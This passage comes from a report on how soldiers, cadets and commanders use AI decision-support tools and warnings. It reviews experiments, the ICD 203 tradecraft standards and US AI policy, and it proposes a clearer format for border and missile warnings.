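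Or personnel may take little notice of AI advice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments on ethical decisions in battle whose surprising result led the researchers to question whether troops would pay attention to decision-support tools at all. Both supporters and critics of these tools tend to assume that troops will.

### Fifty reports in thirty minutes

The West Point and Israeli participants received finished recommendations. Soldiers can also use AI to search the evidence and reach their own conclusions, as in an experiment from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024). In it, 29 German soldiers, aged 20 to 33, had half an hour to analyze 50 news reports. Most of the reports concerned the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, but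 about a third had nothing to do with the attack and merely contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

Fourteen soldiers had a tool based on a language model. It answered questions and showed the passages behind its answers, summarized each report, and labeled people, places, organizations and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Everyone had to cite a source for each answer, and the researchers compared the soldiers' answers with those of seven experienced analysts.

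Soldiers with the AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it. They gained most on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the region. On questions that called for longer, more argumentative answers, the AI made no significant difference. Soldiers with the AI also estimated the likelihood of various claims more as the experts did, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

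The AI did not make the soldiers more confident in their estimates. With members of the public, explanations have sometimes raised confidence without improving accuracy. This difference may be due more to the tool than to the soldiers, because the tool found evidence but gave no argument for a conclusion. The soldiers may also have been unsure because they were short of time. The experts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average, were more confident than either group.

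The AI search gave wrong answers to the two questions that had no positive answer. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the right answer was "nothing". According to Nitzl and colleagues, the language model always found a passage that could answer the question.

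The soldiers did not necessarily repeat these mistakes. On average, the group with the AI did worse than the other group on only one of the 21 questions, so it did better on at least one of the two for which the search gave a wrong answer.

An officer could easily ask a similar question about a warning, such as which reports suggest that the 38 trucks are preparing for an attack. A tool like this one may return a passage even if every report is about Monday's exercise. The officer would then have a citation for a conclusion the evidence does not support. It would be safer to ask what the trucks are doing, or to ask for signs of an exercise as well.

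The tool was a demonstrator from 2024, and newer models may be better at detecting when there is no evidence. The study was small and covered a single event, and one of its authors worked for Aleph Alpha, which built the tool.

### Who counts as an operator?

Some studies about operators or commanders may not have tested any. Nguyen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard for checking alerts about cyberattacks on drones. They call their participants operators, but they required only experience with AI or machine learning and do not describe the participants as soldiers or drone crews.

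This experience did not protect the participants from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, those without an explanation kept a correct judgment 57 percent of the time on average. Those with the dashboard did so much less often, and those with the chatbot least of all. Participants still rated the chatbot's explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90). The researchers had deliberately chosen alerts for which the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so participants had to rely on the explanations more than they might with a well-tested system.

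The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes a method, developed with Australian defense funding, for explaining an AI's decisions to military commanders. In experiments, people who received these explanations trusted the AI more and did better on a resource allocation task than people who received none. But the university's account gives no figures and does not identify the participants as commanders.

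There is also a gap in research on analysts, who usually judge a warning before a commander does. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) proposes research on how analysts work with AI when the evidence is uncertain. According to the paper, it is unclear how analysts use a model's statements about its own uncertainty, or how much those statements affect whether analysts trust and rely on the model.

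### Training, rank, time pressure and accountability

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets resist bad advice. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and decision-making, and includes AI in their courses. But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. The academy had selected them, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

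The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but in the researchers' analysis this knowledge did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The drone study also gives reason to doubt that knowing about AI is enough to prevent this. A better test of training would be to teach a random half of a class how AI systems fail, then compare how often each half accepts right and wrong warnings.

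The evidence on rank comes from surveys of trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the two war colleges to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI system. Each officer rated nine versions of the system, which differed in features such as precision, human control and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.59 for the least precise, and 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. Trust differed only slightly by rank, but most of these officers were already quite senior.

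Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, compared nearly 100 of these officers with almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point result, because cadets can be more careful than civilians but less skeptical than colonels. A rationale that works well on cadets may therefore not have the same effect on the people who will command them. The surveys did not test explanations or measure whether anyone would act on a system's output.

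None of these experiments isolated the effect of time pressure. At West Point, the time limits changed along with how much of the aircraft participants could see. In Germany, both groups of soldiers had 30 minutes. The experts had no time limit, but they also had far more experience. To learn whether a rationale helps an officer who has four minutes, researchers would have to give comparable officers the same warnings and vary only the time.

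Time pressure could make people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A survey cannot reproduce such conditions, and Lushenko acknowledges that the officers answered without the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

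Accountability is the least studied of the four. The West Point cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, and the German soldiers could win vouchers in a raffle, so neither reward depended on being right. The Israeli experiments came closer to testing accountability because they varied how much collateral damage a strike would cause, although harm to civilians is different from blame for the person who approved the strike.

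A commander who expects to be blamed for missing an attack may accept nearly every warning, while one who expects to be blamed for starting a crisis may demand much stronger evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others more for harmful actions than for equally harmful failures to act. If superiors judge commanders the same way, commanders may feel safer ignoring a warning than responding to it.

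Standing orders could matter more than any of this. Kahn and colleagues point out that if military procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the procedures, not from anyone's bias. An officer ordered to respond to every warning above 60 percent will respond to the border warning at 62 percent, whatever the rationale contains.

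## What should a commander be shown with a warning?

A commander who has time to read needs a short message that covers what the sensors detected, how often similar warnings have come true, the best innocent explanation, and what could confirm it or rule it out. A missile warning leaves time for only a line or two, so developers and staff have to do most of the checking before any alarm. No public experiment appears to have tested a complete message like this on commanders. The evidence covers the parts separately and comes mostly from studies of the general public.

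| What the commander receives | What it asks of the reader | Evidence that it helps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source for each claim | Open the source and compare | One experiment, in which most people never opened a link | Minutes, but staff can do it |
| A tested probability, with confidence stated separately | Interpret a number | One small gain; other experiments found none | Seconds |
| The system's record on similar warnings | Judge whether this case resembles the earlier ones | Indirect | Seconds |
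| Evidence for and against rival explanations | Weigh the evidence | A proposal, and mixed results for two-sided explanations | Minutes |
| The observations first, the AI's conclusion later | Form an opinion unaided | People followed fewer wrong answers but were no more accurate overall | About half a minute |

Checking the sources is the easiest part to delegate. An analyst can open them before the warning goes to the commander and mark which claims they support, so that the commander reads the result.

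### A probability that someone has tested

An earlier study led by the Army Research Laboratory, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), asked 445 people to each judge 40 strangers, for example by predicting whether a student would pass a course. Some worked alone, some received an AI's prediction, and some also saw how certain the AI was. The prediction made people more accurate, and the certainty estimate raised their accuracy a little further (p = 0.049). The estimate also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, without significantly slowing them down. In a second experiment, 600 people did about equally well whether the AI's certainty was shown as a single number or a range, and whether it was shown with a needle on a dial or a plot of dots.

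The gain was barely significant, and not every experiment has found one. In the test with law school logic questions, students who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only its answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that most research on uncertainty still examines AI systems without the people who have to use the estimates.

A probability is calibrated if events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Marusich and colleagues checked their estimates against known right answers, and wrote that their method would be "reckless and naive" without them. Nobody has the right answer to a live warning. Their check was also weaker than it sounds. They found that Brier scores below about 0.25 went with correct predictions, which is almost true by definition. The Brier score is the squared difference between the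 probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A yes-or-no prediction is correct when it gives the true answer more than a 50 percent chance, so its error is below 0.5 and its Brier score is below 0.25.

The Brier score is more useful when averaged over many past warnings. Suppose the border system has issued 13 warnings, each with an estimate of 62 percent, and attacks followed two of them. The squared error is 0.14 for each of those two and 0.38 for each of the other 11, an average of 0.35. Lower scores are better, and an estimate of 15 percent every time would have scored 0.13. The commander should therefore see about 15 percent instead of 62 until the results of later warnings justify a different figure.

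An untested number can mislead as badly as confident prose. On October 5, 1960, a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack to the North American air defense command with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway, as the political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts in an article that RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarizes in Russian. The system was new, so it had little track record to justify that figure.

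### The system's record

A commander can read "Attacks followed two of the last 13 warnings like this one" in a few seconds. Nobody appears to have tested such a line on military readers, but the West Point cadets' response to the label "extensively tested" suggests that vague praise for a system is risky.

The hard part is deciding which past warnings count as similar. Warnings about trucks at this crossing are the most relevant, but there may be only 13 of them. Including warnings about all borders could provide hundreds, but most may be of little use for judging a warning about this crossing. The message should give the counts as well as the percentage, so that the commander can see how little evidence there is.

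Someone also has to keep a record of the system's performance. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes after-action reports on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. The record would need to include false alarms nobody acted on and attacks the system missed, since neither would necessarily prompt an investigation.

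### Rival explanations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that software narrow down the possibilities and give evidence for and against each one the user wants to consider, instead of recommending an answer. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the software highlights three. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it.

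This is meant to stop people from fixing on one answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller's paper argues for the approach but doesn't test it. The closest method researchers have tested, two-sided explanations, seemed to help with exam problems but not with common-sense questions. Miller also doubts that the approach would reduce mental effort, and recommends it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions that leave time to explore the options. A warning of an attack within three days fits that description, but a missile warning leaves too little time. The approach also can't replace the alert, because a person or system must first decide that 38 trucks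 justify waking the commander, and that decision already suggests an attack.

The most useful evidence is more likely under one explanation than under another. Thirty-eight trucks could mean an exercise as easily as an attack, so they do little to show which is coming. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies toward Ukraine. That was more informative than another count of vehicles, because an army needs far more blood for a war than for an exercise.

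### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. For the meals it got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion and explanation.

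Other participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, they found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time and followed its suggestion 48 percent of the time instead of 64 percent. None of the three methods was significantly better than the others.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (57 percent against 56), so these participants must have relied less on the AI when it was right. Their accuracy in those cases was roughly 67 percent, calculated from the published averages, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. This trade-off looks better for border warnings, because most of them are false, but a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. Officers might also resist the delay. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions of the system that they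 liked and trusted least.

A commander can't judge a possible attack before hearing of it. But a staff officer could report the 38 trucks, how many there usually are, and Monday's exercise, then ask for the commander's assessment before giving the system's estimate.

### The American standards for written intelligence

American intelligence agencies already have rules for written judgments. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. Its amendments since 2015 mainly concern analysts' training and the handling of complaints. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, several of which apply directly to warnings:

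- Describe the sources and their quality, including their age and the possibility of deception.
- Explain how likely the event is and how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgment.
- Distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong.
- Assess plausible alternatives, and identify what new evidence would change the judgment.
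- Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones.

The directive forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers may confuse the two. They are different, since an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. The directive also assigns percentage ranges to likelihood terms. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent.

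This vocabulary can mislead commanders about rare events. A 15 percent chance of attack counts as "very unlikely", so a commander may dismiss the warning even though the chance is 15 times the usual 1 percent. The probability and the usual rate should therefore appear next to any such phrase.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing, asks how to verify whether language models meet these standards. It notes that the models may invent sources and give different outputs for identical inputs, but doesn't propose a test.

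Simple software can check that each source exists, that the words for likelihood match the stated probability, and that no sentence mixes likelihood with confidence. To test consistency, developers can give the model the same border data 20 times and count how often its conclusion changes. To test objectivity, they can add a memo in which the commander predicts an attack and see whether the assessment shifts.

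People have to judge whether an alternative explanation is serious or included only for show. The directive already requires agencies to evaluate their own reports against the standards, so the same graders could score human and machine reports without knowing which were which. High scores would not show that the warnings were true, because a report on the 38 trucks could pass every formal check even if the satellite's clock was wrong.

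### Official principles and the 2026 strategy

Official AI principles do not require a rationale with every warning. The US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles include traceability, which means that relevant personnel should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. A headquarters could arguably satisfy both with good training and records, even if its software issued alerts without reasons.

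In January, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. It tells the military to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy does not repeal the 2020 principles by name, but it orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with its directives. Its public text does not require AI outputs to come with reasons.

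The strategy also calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Frequent replacement would make a track record hard to build. If the border system issues one warning a month and gets a new model every three months, each model will issue about three warnings before the next one replaces it. Developers can partly solve this by running each new model on stored data from past warnings. Those cases have to be secret or more recent than the model's training data, because a model trained on reports of an attack can appear to predict it.

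The White House's later *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, emphasizes testing more. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention explainability or traceability. Agencies must submit standard testing methods within 120 days, and the memorandum calls for an AI test range if funding is available. The testing methods could include tests of what officers do with a warning, though the memorandum doesn't require this.

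### One warning, rewritten

Suppose a language model writes this about the border:

> We assess with high confidence that an attack is highly likely within three days. Multiple sources confirm that a large column is moving to its starting positions under cover of darkness. Our extensively tested model puts the risk at 62 percent.

A better message might be:

> A radar satellite detected 38 trucks near the crossing at 02:10 (image attached). The usual number at that hour is 6. The chance of an attack within three days is about 15 percent, compared with about 1 percent in an ordinary three-day period. Confidence in this estimate is low. Attacks followed two of the 13 earlier warnings like this one, and the estimate does not take into account an army exercise that starts nearby on Monday (notice attached). The trucks may be going there. Nobody has yet checked whether the trucks belong to units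 in the exercise, or whether the satellite's clock is right. Software issued this warning and a language model wrote the text. An analyst has confirmed the number of trucks.

| Change | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences for likelihood and confidence | Directive 203 requires them | A rule, not a finding |
| 15 percent, with the usual rate, instead of "highly likely" and 62 percent | Certainty estimates made people slightly more accurate | One barely significant result |
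| Two of 13 instead of "extensively tested" | Cadets followed advisers with that label more often, though they were no better | Good against the label, indirect for the replacement |
| No "multiple sources" | There was only one, and people in the used-car experiment trusted agreement that meant nothing | One experiment |
| No "under cover of darkness" | The data do not reveal why the trucks moved at night | Directive 203's rule on separating information from judgment |
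| The exercise | Directive 203 and Miller both call for alternatives | Mixed results for two-sided explanations |
| Attached image and notice | Links helped people reject wrong answers | One experiment |
| A list of what nobody has checked | Directive 203 asks for evidence that would change the judgment | Untested |
| A statement that AI was involved | Officials learned this about the report on the Chinese ship only after planning an operation | One real case |

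The better message is about three times as long, so it could do worse if officers skim it. A headquarters could compare the two versions in an exercise with the same mix of true and false warnings. To detect a drop from 50 to 40 percent in the share of false warnings that officers accept, it would need about 390 independent judgments of false warnings for each version. Twenty officers judging 20 false warnings each would make 400 judgments, but the headquarters would need more because one officer's judgments tend to resemble each other.

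### Are explanations the wrong tool?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would stop trying to build users' trust with post-hoc explanations. They consider such explanations paradoxical because a model with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box and would not need explaining. They conclude that any explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful, or nobody can know how faithful it is. They would instead have experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance, so that people could rely on it without understanding how it works.

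The faithfulness experiments support much of this, but the paradox is too strong. The experiments on predicting a model's answers found that an explanation can be partly faithful and still useful. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the better border message. The image, the record and the exercise notice are evidence about the world and the system's performance, not explanations of the model.

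Certification, like any track record, can't establish whether tonight's warning is true. Somebody has to check that by finding out which units the trucks belong to. The proposal is most convincing for systems that issue many warnings that soon prove right or wrong, and least convincing for those that warn of nuclear attack.

### When there is no time to read

A nuclear warning may leave no time for any of this. Dagens' *What happens in the first minutes after a nuclear missile launch*, which draws on a popular book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, gives rough figures for the United States. The president hears of a launch within about three minutes, radar confirms it after eight or nine, and an intercontinental missile arrives after about 30. According to Orlando, faster missiles that can evade radar could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words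 a minute, the better border message would take more than half a minute to read, and a page of argument would take about two minutes.

More text could also do harm. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The objection is therefore right about long rationales, but a few fixed lines might still help:

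- Two satellites detected the launch, or only one did.
- Radar has confirmed it, has not confirmed it, or cannot detect it yet because it is still below the horizon.
- The sensor has passed its fault check, or it has not.

AI could help fill in these lines. Agahi describes proposals for software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and looks for unusual readings from a faulty sensor. The commander would have little to read because the software runs these checks, but the checks can't show why anyone would launch.

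Everything else has to happen before a warning arrives. Developers can replay the false alarms caused by the Moon in 1960 and by sunlit clouds in 1983, alongside simulated attacks, to test whether the display would reveal the fault. Officers can practice until they know where each line appears and what it means. Leaders can decide which steps, such as alerting crews, a warning from a single unconfirmed sensor justifies and which it never does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind, and these tests would fit naturally into such reviews.

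Simulated warnings used in tests can be mistaken for real ones. In November 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on live American warning displays as a massive Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to establish that the warning was false. Simulated warnings should run on equipment with no connection to the real system.
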